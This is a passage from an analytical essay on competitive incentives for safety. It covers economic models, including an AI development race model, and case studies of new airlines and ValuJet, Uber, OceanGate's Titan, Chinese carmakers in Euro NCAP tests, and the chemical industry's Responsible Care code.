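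A firm can also gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983. Suppose a mandatory test adds $1 to the leader's cost per unit and $4 to its smaller rivals' cost, because the leader can spread the expense over more sales. If the market price then rises by $3, the leader earns an extra $2 on every unit it continues to sell, even if its rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that raising rivals' costs can be safer for the leader than cutting prices to drive out a competitor, since it doesn't require a period of losses.

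These theories suggest that a leader will want its own safety practice to become compulsory when it would be relatively expensive for followers. Critics now accuse AI companies of seeking rules for this reason. But a leader sincerely concerned about careless rivals would also want the rule to bind everyone. A proposal that exempts small firms, or that would force the leader to do more than it already does, is harder to explain as an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

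### Shared reputation and free riding

Leading firms may also want others to be careful because an accident at one firm can damage them all. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described this in 2002 as a "reputation commons". When the public can't tell which firms are careful, it judges the industry as a whole. A firm that improves its safety then pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its competitors, so each firm is tempted to free ride by enjoying the industry's good name without paying to maintain it.

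Firms can respond by making it easier to tell them apart, for example by publishing their accident records or seeking certification, so that a careful firm keeps more of the benefit of its own work. Firms can also raise standards together. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and compares them. The chemical industry wrote a common safety code for similar reasons. Nuclear operators were a small group with few newcomers, so their example is less relevant to industries where a new firm can start up and ignore the agreement.

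### What the first firm pays

Going first can be expensive even when every company must follow the same rules. In 2017, the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk medical device to market in the United States spent 34 percent longer in the approval process than the companies that followed, a difference of 7.2 months. That implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that this delay costs at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

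Approval became meaningfully faster once the regulator published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that pioneers waited longer because the regulator was unsure what to ask for. The newness of the technology had little to do with the delay. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they can't afford the wait. Earlier research on drugs found that early entrants had an advantage, so the result may not hold for every regulated product.

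Stern studied compulsory approval, but voluntary safety work may have a similar cost structure. The first company to test for a new danger has to invent the test, and later companies can use the published method. This makes large, well-funded firms more likely to invent safety practices, but it also gives every firm a reason to wait for another to develop the test.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a follower is deciding whether to adopt a safety test that the market leader already uses. The test would delay the follower's next product by two months, which would cost it $80 million in lost sales. It would also win $50 million from cautious customers, who buy only from companies that run the test. Without the test, the follower has a 10 percent chance of a $200 million penalty, so adoption saves it $20 million on average. The benefits come to $70 million, which is less than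 the cost, so the follower does not adopt. It would adopt if the chance of the penalty were above 15 percent. At 20 percent, for example, adoption saves $40 million on average and the benefits come to $90 million.

Suppose the $50 million came from the 10 percent of customers who are cautious, and sales to them grow in proportion to their share of all customers. The table shows the follower's expected gain or loss from adoption, in millions of dollars.

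| Share of cautious customers | No penalty | 10% chance of penalty | 20% chance of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −55 | −35 | −15 |
| 10% | −30 | −10 | +10 |
| 15% | −5 | +15 | +35 |
| 20% | +20 | +40 | +60 |

The follower adopts the safety norm without any threat of punishment if enough customers are cautious, but if few are, it won't adopt the norm even at a 20 percent chance of the penalty. A regulator and a large group of cautious customers can therefore substitute for each other to some extent.

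When firms share a reputation, a follower's safety test also benefits the other firms, but the follower mostly ignores that benefit. Suppose there are five firms, an accident at the follower would cost each of them $100 million in lost trust, and the test cuts the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent. The test is then worth $25 million to the industry but only $5 million to the follower. At a 10 percent chance of the penalty, the follower's own benefits rise from $70 million to $75 million, still less than the $80 million cost. With the other four firms' share, the total benefit is $95 million. The others could gain by paying the follower $10 million to adopt the test, or by sharing a method that shortens the delay. If their help cut the delay to one month and halved the cost, the follower would adopt the test without any payment.

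### Racing to finish first

The follower in this example loses some sales if it is late. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a harsher situation in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner matters. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to apply, from none to complete. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At full enmity, a team considers such a victory as bad as a disaster.

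When enmity is full and the range of skill is as wide as the range of safety, teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each choose a safety level of one divided by the number of teams. The risk of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If every team instead knows everyone's skill, the average risk rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. A team that knows it is ahead can take a little more care, but in a close race the leader has to cut safety to stay in front.

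Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. They also found, to their surprise, that information increases the danger. In the case above, the average risk is the same whether teams know everyone's skill or only their own, so the whole increase comes from teams learning their own skill. When enmity is low, more teams can also reduce the danger, because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions.

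In a model where teams know each other's skill and consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team. A lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent risk of disaster, and if the second team closes half the gap, the risk rises to 85 percent. A fast follower could therefore weaken a leader's safety practice without overtaking it. The result depends on strong assumptions: a single winner, no customers who prefer a careful company, no regulator, and no agreement between the teams. AI companies today sell competing products side by side, so the model fits a future race for a decisive advantage better than present competition.

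### Where the accounts disagree

The reputation and race models concern different kinds of information, though they seem to give opposite advice about openness. King and colleagues' analysis favors information that lets outsiders tell firms apart, such as a published accident record, from which customers can learn who is careful. In the race model, information makes things worse, but this is information about how close the race is, which rivals can learn from a published test of ability. A company that publishes both could strengthen one incentive for safety and weaken another.

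The accounts also differ on how leading firms behave. In the race model, a secure lead lets a team be more careful. Phillips and Zuckerman expect a secure firm to be more willing to depart from convention, which could mean either more safety or less. Stigler would expect the leader to seek a law, and Salop and Scheffman would add that it may accept a costly one.

They disagree most about low-status firms. DiMaggio and Powell's theory implies that a weak firm, unsure what works, will imitate a successful one. Fligstein and McAdam also expect challengers to follow the rules most of the time. But Leblebici and colleagues found that marginal firms in radio broke the rules, and Phillips and Zuckerman found the same among low-ranking law firms and analysts. *Stuck in the Middle*, a theoretical article on how innovations spread, tries to reconcile such conflicting results by proposing two patterns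 of adoption, which differ in the status of the organizations that start a practice and of those that take it up. The article does not test this proposal.

Much of the disagreement may be explained by whether the low-ranking firm has less demanding customers to sell to. Christensen's theory implies that a newcomer can leave out protections until it wants more demanding buyers. If those buyers already distrust it, it then has more reason to conform than a well-known company does. The share of cautious customers matters in the same way in the worked example.

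A low-ranking firm may also imitate a safety norm on paper while deviating from it in practice. If the follower in the example could win the $50 million from cautious customers by publishing a safety policy without running the test, it would also avoid the delay. Anyone who counted policies would class it as an imitator, although an inspection of its products would show that it had deviated. How often firms do this probably depends on whether customers or regulators can check that the test took place.

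## 1978 to 2025: newcomers in transport that ignored, changed or adopted safety practice

Transport is useful for testing these theories because governments count transport accidents and newcomers have often entered markets that already had safety rules. New US airlines mostly accepted the rules but had less experience of applying them. Uber operated outside the taxi rules until legislators wrote new ones. The submersible company OceanGate refused its industry's usual certification. Chinese carmakers failed Europe's crash tests at first and later passed them.

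### New US airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between US states and what they could charge. Congress then phased out these controls, and the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985 (Savage, 1999, *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*). The safety rules stayed in force, so a new airline still had to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its aircraft, manuals and staff met federal standards. But the FAA was short of inspectors, and the number per airline fell from 4 to 1.5 over the same years.

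Critics feared that price competition would stop established airlines from doing more for safety than the law required. To look for an effect, Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, estimated the chance that a passenger would die on a given flight, weighting each fatal accident by the share of passengers who died. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, reports that from 1979 to 1986 this risk was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. Barnett and Higgins put the newcomers' risk at twelve times that of the trunklines, the largest established airlines, and estimated that the difference had cut recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half.

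The newcomers' figure rests on three crashes at three different airlines. The other 16 airlines had no passenger deaths. If nearly everyone on board died in each crash, the 19 airlines made about 2.6 million flights in total. At the established airlines' rate, we would expect about 0.2 such crashes in that many flights, and the chance of three or more would be roughly 1 in 650. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. With one fewer crash, the newcomers' risk would have been nine times the established airlines' instead of almost fourteen.

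Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler reached a conclusion more favorable to the newcomers in the same year. They compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones from 1982 to 1985 on maintenance spending, FAA inspection results, near midair collisions and accidents. The newcomers' accident rate was higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also found weak evidence that the newcomers spent relatively more on maintenance and had fewer near midair collisions.

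The two studies disagree partly because Kanafani and Keeler counted all accidents, which officially include a flight on which one person breaks a bone, while Barnett and Higgins counted deaths. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found the same pattern in a single set of data for 1979 to 1985. New and established jet airlines did not differ significantly on five of six safety measures, but the newcomers had about four times the rate of fatal accidents. Rose's research suggests that inexperience may be a reason, since airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents and fewer dangerous incidents, but experience made little difference to the total number of accidents.

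The studies also differed in which airlines they counted as new. Kanafani and Keeler included Continental because it had come back from bankruptcy, and they classed Southwest as new but the similar Pacific Southwest as established. Studies of fatal accidents often included World Airlines, which had flown charters for years and had two accidents on very few flights. *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* (McKenzie, 1991) added that Barnett and Higgins had assumed deregulation had not made the established airlines safer, although their rapid growth also gave them experience. McKenzie was arguing for deregulation in a magazine published by the Cato Institute, which supports free markets, but the objection is reasonable.

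Later data mostly supported the less favorable view of newcomers. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, covered 79 airlines in their first five years and 203 older ones. The table gives its results with those of the other studies, all but the first as rates per million departures. A pilot deviation occurs when a pilot breaks an air traffic rule.

| Study and period | Measure | New airlines | Established airlines |
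|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins, 1979–86 | Risk of death per flight | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 11.8 million |
| Oster and Zorn, 1979–85 | Fatal accidents | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| GAO, 1990–94 | Accidents, large airlines | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| GAO, 1990–94 | Accidents, commuter airlines | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| GAO, 1990–94 | FAA enforcement actions | 149 | 73 |
| Savage, 1991–95 | Accidents and incidents | 75.9 | 50.5 |
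| Savage, 1991–95 | Pilot deviations | 14.8 | 24.6 |

The GAO's figure for new large airlines comes from only about four accidents, so it has the same weakness as Barnett and Higgins's. Enforcement actions were much more common, and new airlines had twice the rate of established ones, although 42 percent of the new airlines had none. FAA officials thought that some fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. Money may have mattered too. Rose found that when an airline's operating margin was five percentage points higher, its rate of fatal accidents tended to be more than 15 percent lower. The link seemed strongest at small and medium-sized airlines.

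None of this made flying more dangerous overall, because the newcomers carried few passengers and the established airlines kept improving. Savage estimated that new airlines caused 1.3 extra deaths a year, but that deregulation as a whole saved 200 to 300 lives a year because cheaper flights led people to fly instead of drive.

### ValuJet and the regulator

ValuJet, a low-fare airline based in Atlanta, began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 52 by May 1996. It kept its costs down partly by hiring other companies to maintain its aircraft. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* of 1997, ValuJet had contracts with 21 maintenance firms, three of which did its heaviest work. One of the three, SabreTech, relied on temporary workers from other contractors. They made up three-quarters of the 587 people who recorded hours on three ValuJet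 aircraft there in early 1996.

SabreTech's workers removed old oxygen generators from those aircraft. The generators make oxygen for passengers' masks through a chemical reaction that also produces great heat. The workers did not fit the safety caps that would have stopped the generators from going off by accident. SabreTech sent the generators to ValuJet in cardboard boxes as ordinary company freight. ValuJet had no authority to carry hazardous materials, but its staff loaded the boxes onto Flight 592 in Miami on May 11, 1996. A fire broke out in the hold, and the plane crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

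The FAA had known for months that ValuJet was in trouble. In February 1996 an office at its headquarters recommended in a report that the agency consider making the airline apply for certification again, but neither ValuJet nor the local FAA office received the report until after the crash. The agency began a special inspection, and on February 29 it told ValuJet that its culture might conflict with safety. It also required the airline to ask permission before growing further. According to Ramon Lopez of *Flight International*, neither side disclosed this restriction, and ValuJet told the public that it was slowing down to "smooth out some rough edges".

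The FAA inspector in charge of ValuJet's flight operations later testified, "I had no right to step in and request that they be slowed." He said the airline had been doing everything it was supposed to. No inspector responsible for ValuJet's maintenance had completed an inspection of SabreTech. FlightGlobal reported that three days after the crash, the head of the FAA, David Hinson, told a Senate committee that low-cost airlines were as safe as the major ones and that there was "no grey area".

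The FAA soon changed its position, and in June ValuJet agreed to stop flying. According to CNNfn's *ValuJet expansion halted* (1996), the FAA allowed the airline nine aircraft when it resumed service that autumn, later raised the limit to 15, and in December refused its request to expand again. The FAA also planned to limit other new airlines' growth and their use of outside maintenance firms. In 1997 ValuJet merged with AirTran, another low-fare airline, and took its name.

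The NTSB concluded that ValuJet's failure to oversee SabreTech was a cause of the accident and that the FAA's weak oversight contributed to it. It also found that the flight would probably not have crashed if the FAA had required fire detectors and extinguishers in such cargo holds, as the board had recommended in 1988. Many other airlines also had procedures for hazardous company freight that did not fully comply with the regulations. The accident led the FAA in 1998 to require detection and extinguishing systems in these holds on all passenger airlines, established firms as well as newcomers.

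ValuJet's practice of outsourcing maintenance did spread, however. In 2008 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that major US airlines were spending 64 percent of their maintenance budgets on outside firms, up from 37 percent in 1996. Cost pressure probably explains more of this increase than imitation of ValuJet does. The established airlines outsourced more after the regulator had begun to pay more attention to how airlines supervised outside maintenance.

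### Uber and the taxi rules

Many large US cities required taxi drivers to carry commercial insurance and hold a special license, which often involved checking their fingerprints against criminal records. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 with licensed limousine drivers. In 2012, two smaller rivals, Lyft and Sidecar, became the first there to offer app-based rides with ordinary people driving their own cars. Uber waited until April 2013, when it announced that it would offer such rides wherever a competitor had operated for 30 days without enforcement. The company best known for ignoring taxi rules was therefore copying other newcomers, because it would have lost business by obeying rules that nobody enforced against them.

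*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) studies companies for which "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan", and Uber is a leading example. Such a company works in a legal gray area, grows quickly until it is "too big to ban", and then asks its users to put pressure on politicians. Pollman and Barry thought this strategy suited well-funded start-ups with products that can spread fast and customers who are easy to reach. Uber could show legislators a service that their voters already used, whereas an ordinary lobbyist asks for a new law before the business begins.

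California's utilities regulator created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies in September 2013. It required them to check drivers' criminal records, inspect cars and provide $1 million of insurance during trips, but didn't require fingerprints. Uber's commercial checks searched records by name and other personal details and generally went back seven years. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles said these checks had missed 25 drivers with serious criminal records. In 2016 Uber agreed to pay at least $10 million to settle their lawsuit, which accused the company of misleading customers about safety.

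On December 31, 2013, a driver waiting for an Uber ride request hit a family in San Francisco and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu. Uber said its insurance policy did not apply because the driver was not on a trip, which exposed a gap in the insurance rules. The California legislature accepted Uber's business model but rejected its view of when the company's responsibility began, and in 2014 it passed a law requiring insurance whenever a driver had the app switched on.

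The clearest contest was over fingerprint checks, which Austin, Texas, required. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the city's rules, lost in May 2016, and stopped operating there. A year later the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules with a statewide law that did not require fingerprinting, and both companies returned. Most other states passed similar laws.

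Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call this pattern disruptive regulation. The newcomer disregards the old rules, and legislators then write separate rules for it while leaving the old ones in force for taxis. They argue that Uber, the challenger, largely captured the regulatory process, whereas George Stigler had expected established industries to do so. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more sympathetic to such conduct and points to the opportunities for democratic feedback it can create.

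Uber accepted safety demands more often where a regulator could bar it from operating. London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license in 2017, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. The authority refused again in 2019, after unauthorized drivers used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and each time it won a temporary license only after changing its procedures. Comparing London with Texas gives better evidence of the regulator's effect than comparing different companies, because the firm and the product were the same in both places.

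### Did ride-hailing make passengers safer?

Nobody can reliably compare crime on Uber trips with crime in taxis, because taxi companies publish no comparable figures. In its first US safety report, released in 2019, Uber counted 3,045 sexual assaults on 1.3 billion trips in 2018, or about one for every 430,000 trips. The victims included drivers as well as riders, and riders made up nearly half of the people accused. The report covered only the five most serious of Uber's 21 categories of sexual assault and misconduct. In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported from court records that Uber had received reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 US trips between 2017 and 2022. Uber had published 12,522 for that period. The larger number includes many less serious complaints, such as comments and gestures, and unverified reports.

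Uber's app also recorded who the driver and passenger were and tracked the route, protections that a taxi hailed in the street lacked. In 2018, a year before it went public, Uber added an emergency button and began repeating its driver checks every year. That timing fits Christensen's theory that a newcomer adds safeguards as it seeks more demanding customers, although Uber also faced pressure from lawsuits and press reports to add them.

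Road deaths have been studied more, but the findings conflict. Brad Greenwood and Sunil Wattal compared Californian cities before and after Uber's cheaper service arrived, and reported in 2017 that deaths in drunk-driving crashes had fallen by 3.6 to 5.6 percent. Noli Brazil and David Kirk found no effect on traffic deaths in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found that total traffic deaths rose by about 3 percent after ride-hailing came to a city, possibly because of the time drivers spend on the road between passengers.

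In 2021, Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis used Uber's own data on how many trips people took in each neighborhood, while earlier researchers mostly knew only the date Uber entered a city. They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1 percent and all traffic deaths by 4 percent. They depended on Uber for the data, but their method is more convincing because a city where Uber has just arrived may have hardly any rides. On balance, ride-hailing probably saved lives on the road, mostly by giving drinkers another way home. This benefit came from cheap and plentiful rides, and it doesn't show that weaker driver checks were harmless.

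### OceanGate and the *Titan*

Companies that take people to great depths normally have their submersibles certified by a classification society, such as DNV or the American Bureau of Shipping, whose engineers check the design, watch the construction and test the finished vessel. US law did not clearly require certification for a craft that dived in international waters, but the industry expected it. OceanGate, founded in Washington State in 2009, built the hull of its *Titan* largely from carbon fiber instead of the usual metal and never had the vessel certified.

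The company explained its decision in a 2019 blog post, arguing that operators' mistakes cause most accidents at sea, that certification does little to prevent them, and that teaching an outside body about every innovation would slow the company down. The last argument has some force, since no classification society had an established standard for a carbon-fiber hull that would carry people so deep. But in 2019 DNV certified a new type of submersible, built by Triton Submarines, another young company, for repeated dives to the bottom of the deepest ocean trench. Its titanium hull made certification easier, but the process had not prevented a newcomer from building something new.

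In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a report that criticized the lack of testing on the hull, and the company fired him. In March more than three dozen submersible experts signed a letter to Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive. They urged him to have the *Titan* tested under DNV's supervision and warned that his experimental approach could lead to a catastrophe with serious consequences for everyone in the industry. The letter, written five years before the accident, raised the concern about shared reputation that King, Lenox and Barnett described. Will Kohnen, who led the group, later said that Rush had called him to complain that industry standards stifled innovation. The experts could only try to persuade Rush, because they had nothing he needed.

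The *Titan* reached the wreck of the *Titanic* several times in 2021 and 2022, carrying customers who paid up to $250,000 each. On June 18, 2023, it imploded on the way down, killing Rush and the four others on board.

In August 2025, the US Coast Guard published its findings on the Titan submersible's implosion and blamed mainly OceanGate's inadequate processes for design, certification, maintenance and inspection. Nobody had certified the hull or properly investigated signs of damage from earlier dives, according to PortNews (2025), and outdoor storage had probably weakened it further. *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable* (Bahgat, 2025) reports that the investigators also described a "toxic workplace culture" and "intimidation tactics". OceanGate had called its passengers "mission specialists" and presented its dives as research, which helped it stay outside the rules for passenger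 vessels.

The NTSB's report followed in October and focused on the engineering. It found that the hull had manufacturing flaws and did not meet the requirements for strength and durability, and that OceanGate had not tested it enough to know this. The company relied on sensors to detect the sound of cracking in the carbon fiber. After a dive in July 2022, they recorded a loud bang and a change in how the hull behaved under pressure. The NTSB concluded that the hull had been damaged then, and that OceanGate had misread the data and kept using the hull.

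Here the established firms' knowledge still applied to the new technology. The experts could not have said when a carbon-fiber hull would fail, but they knew how to find out by testing it repeatedly under supervision. Rush became confident after a handful of successful dives, although Henderson and Clark's theory suggests that a newcomer might avoid the false confidence that comes from a long safe record.

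Established practice has prevailed so far. No company has taken up OceanGate's approach. The Coast Guard's board made 17 recommendations, several of which would extend government oversight of submersibles. The board's chair, Jason Neubauer, also wanted a clear path for companies with new ideas that current rules don't cover, according to WorldPorts' *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely "Preventable"* (2025).

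### Chinese cars and Europe's crash tests

European law sets a minimum standard of crash protection for new cars. Since 1997 Euro NCAP, a separate program supported by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has run harder tests and published the results as star ratings. Established carmakers resisted at first, saying the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo earned four within months. An outside body set this norm, and the established firms had adopted it by the time Chinese brands arrived.

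The first Chinese brands in Europe did badly in crash tests. In 2005 the German motoring club ADAC followed Euro NCAP's method and crashed a Landwind X6, a sport utility vehicle, into a barrier at 64 kilometers an hour. The car earned no stars. The Brilliance BS6, a large sedan, earned one star in 2007. The law allowed both cars on the road, but pictures of the wrecks appeared across Europe, and neither brand established itself there.

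Chinese cars later improved quickly. Geely's Emgrand EC7 and the MG6 each earned four stars from Euro NCAP in 2011, and the Qoros 3 earned five in 2013. The table gives Euro NCAP's scores for four five-star cars.

| Car | Year | Adult occupants | Child occupants | Pedestrians and other road users | Safety technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qoros 3 | 2013 | 95% | 87% | 77% | 81% |
| BYD Atto 3 | 2022 | 91% | 89% | 69% | 74% |
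| MG4 | 2022 | 83% | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| BYD Seal | 2023 | 89% | 87% | 82% | 76% |

The tests became harder between 2013 and 2022, so the later cars' lower scores don't mean they protect people less well. Not every model did well, however. The MG3 earned four stars in 2025, but its driver's seat came partly loose in a crash test, and Euro NCAP warned buyers about it.

These companies had several reasons to meet the test. An unknown brand needs to reassure buyers, and earning five stars is easier than building a reputation over decades. Many company fleets also prefer cars with high ratings. China had started a similar program in 2006, so carmakers had to prepare for such tests at home. They could also buy the expertise. Geely bought Volvo in 2010, and Qoros hired experienced European managers and engineers. This fits Hill and Rothaermel's view that established firms keep some influence through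 assets that newcomers need.

### What made the difference

| Case | Could someone refuse entry? | Could buyers see safety? | Who bore the harm? | Whose practice prevailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New airlines | Yes, but the FAA was slow to act | Hardly | Passengers and crew | The regulator's, which became stricter |
| Uber in the US | Cities could, until states overruled them | Partly | Riders, drivers and other road users | Mostly the newcomer's |
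| OceanGate | Nobody did | Only that the vessel had no certificate | Customers and the chief executive | The established firms' |
| Chinese cars | Only below the legal minimum | Yes, through stars | Occupants and other road users | The outside test's |

The power to refuse entry helped only when regulators were willing to use it. The FAA could have grounded ValuJet in February 1996 but waited until 110 people had died. Austin enforced its rule, but the state overruled the city. Uber's concessions in London suggest that a credible refusal can change a newcomer's conduct even after the newcomer has become popular. Euro NCAP can't keep any car off the market, but Chinese carmakers still worked to meet its standard.

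Euro NCAP did not need that power because its star ratings let buyers compare cars before anyone was hurt. Airline passengers had nothing similar. Rose's review found that an airline in a fatal crash lost perhaps 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic and that most of the effect passed within two months. Uber's passengers could see a driver's rating but could learn little from it about the driver's criminal record. OceanGate's customers signed a waiver that mentioned the risk of death and the lack of certification, but they could not judge the hull themselves. Information seems to help most when an independent body presents it in a form that buyers can understand and compare.

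Whether decision-makers shared the risk mattered less than one might expect. Rush dived in his own vessel, so he had every reason to want it to be safe, but he misjudged the danger. Whether the risk fell on outsiders mattered more, because customers had little reason to demand protection for them. Sofia Liu's family had not ordered a ride, and it took a law to close the insurance gap that her death revealed. Euro NCAP addresses this problem by including pedestrians in its star rating, so a carmaker that wants five stars has to protect people who are not its customers.

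All four cases are famous, three of them because something went wrong, which makes newcomers look more reckless than they usually are. Of the 29 new large airlines in the GAO's study, 26 had no accidents in five years, and hardly anyone remembers them. Triton is much less well known than OceanGate. The Uber case is biased in the opposite direction, because companies that broke the rules and were quickly shut down left little for researchers to study. Of this evidence, only the airline research counts both careful and careless newcomers, and even its estimates of fatal risk depend on a few crashes.

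## 1985 to today: safety codes written by leading chemical and DNA-synthesis firms

Leading chemical firms wrote a voluntary safety code, called Responsible Care, after an accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. Two decades later, companies that make DNA to order wrote their own codes after a dispute about how carefully to check what customers were buying. Researchers can compare chemical companies that signed Responsible Care with those that did not, including the many that never made the news, because the US government has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from individual factories since 1987.

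### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the US public with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so the companies shared a reputation that no single firm could repair.

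Canadian chemical producers started a program called Responsible Care in 1985. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the leading US trade association, adopted its own version in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Chemical executives sat on the association's board, and its roughly 180 member firms produced most of the industry's output. More than a thousand smaller companies did not belong and could ignore the program.

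Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six sets of rules, with more than 100 practices. They covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and emergency planning with the plant's neighbors. The rules prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. For example, members had to work on the "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but the rules set no target, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

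Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the reports. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. Antitrust law also limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another. The association relied mainly on meetings at which executives with poor results might feel embarrassed, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear industry's institute, by contrast, could pass its findings to a government regulator and did so twice. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

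A code without penalties can fail because careless firms join it to look respectable, or because firms become less careful after joining. In both cases, the public sees many polluting members. An association can prevent the first problem by testing applicants, but the second requires it to keep checking members.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the smallest spill of each that a company must report by law. That minimum is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

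They then compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Suppose that plants with 200 workers in some branch usually release 1,000 weighted pounds a year. A 200-worker plant in that branch that releases 1,500 would count as dirty, even if plants in another branch release far more. A firm's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

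Firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, if they were large, specialized in chemicals or had well-known names. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to belong, although King and Lenox noted that members might only have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The difference was small, about a ninth of the usual spread in firms' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. But that comparison can show the effect of membership only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox thought the evidence that members improved more slowly was weak, but they were more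 confident that membership had not made firms improve faster.

They also compared how fast companies cut their total toxic emissions before and after the code began. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how many percentage points the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Each firm with itself | 11.9 | 1.1 |
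| Between plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Each plant with itself | 19.3 | 10.7 |

The gap between members and non-members was statistically significant in all four comparisons. King and Lenox suggested that the code might have helped most outside the association, by turning critics' attention to companies that had not signed. Members may also have had fewer easy reductions left to make. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members' slower improvement did not mean they were getting dirtier.

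None of this fully separates the effect of membership from differences between the firms that joined and those that didn't. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked at outside pressure on a company's other plants, which could push the company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. If local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company because Dow has to do part of the work anyway. The New Jersey rules do not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana become dirtier or cleaner when such pressure makes their company more likely to join, membership is probably the cause.

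Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this increase offset roughly four years of progress. This is the best evidence that members slackened. The estimate depends on the assumption that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another plant of the same company, which might not always hold.

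The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but even the lower estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

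Companies may have their own reasons to prevent explosions, which can destroy their equipment and kill their workers, but their everyday emissions mostly harm other people. If so, members may have followed the parts of the code that served their own interests and neglected the rest.

The code also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the code existed. Members thus got much of what they wanted from the code without cutting pollution faster than other companies. This may have weakened the pressure on them to do more.

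### The move to outside certification

Critics asked for outside checks early on. The Australian law professor Gunningham (1994) recommended that government and other third parties oversee the program. King and Lenox likewise thought it needed well-informed outsiders and explicit penalties.

The association introduced voluntary reviews by other members in 1996. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member, and the requirement took effect in 2005. By 2002 government rules covered about 75 percent of the code's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so many of the practices had become compulsory for firms outside the association too. The same accidents worried both legislators and the industry, so legislators may have written these rules without copying the code.

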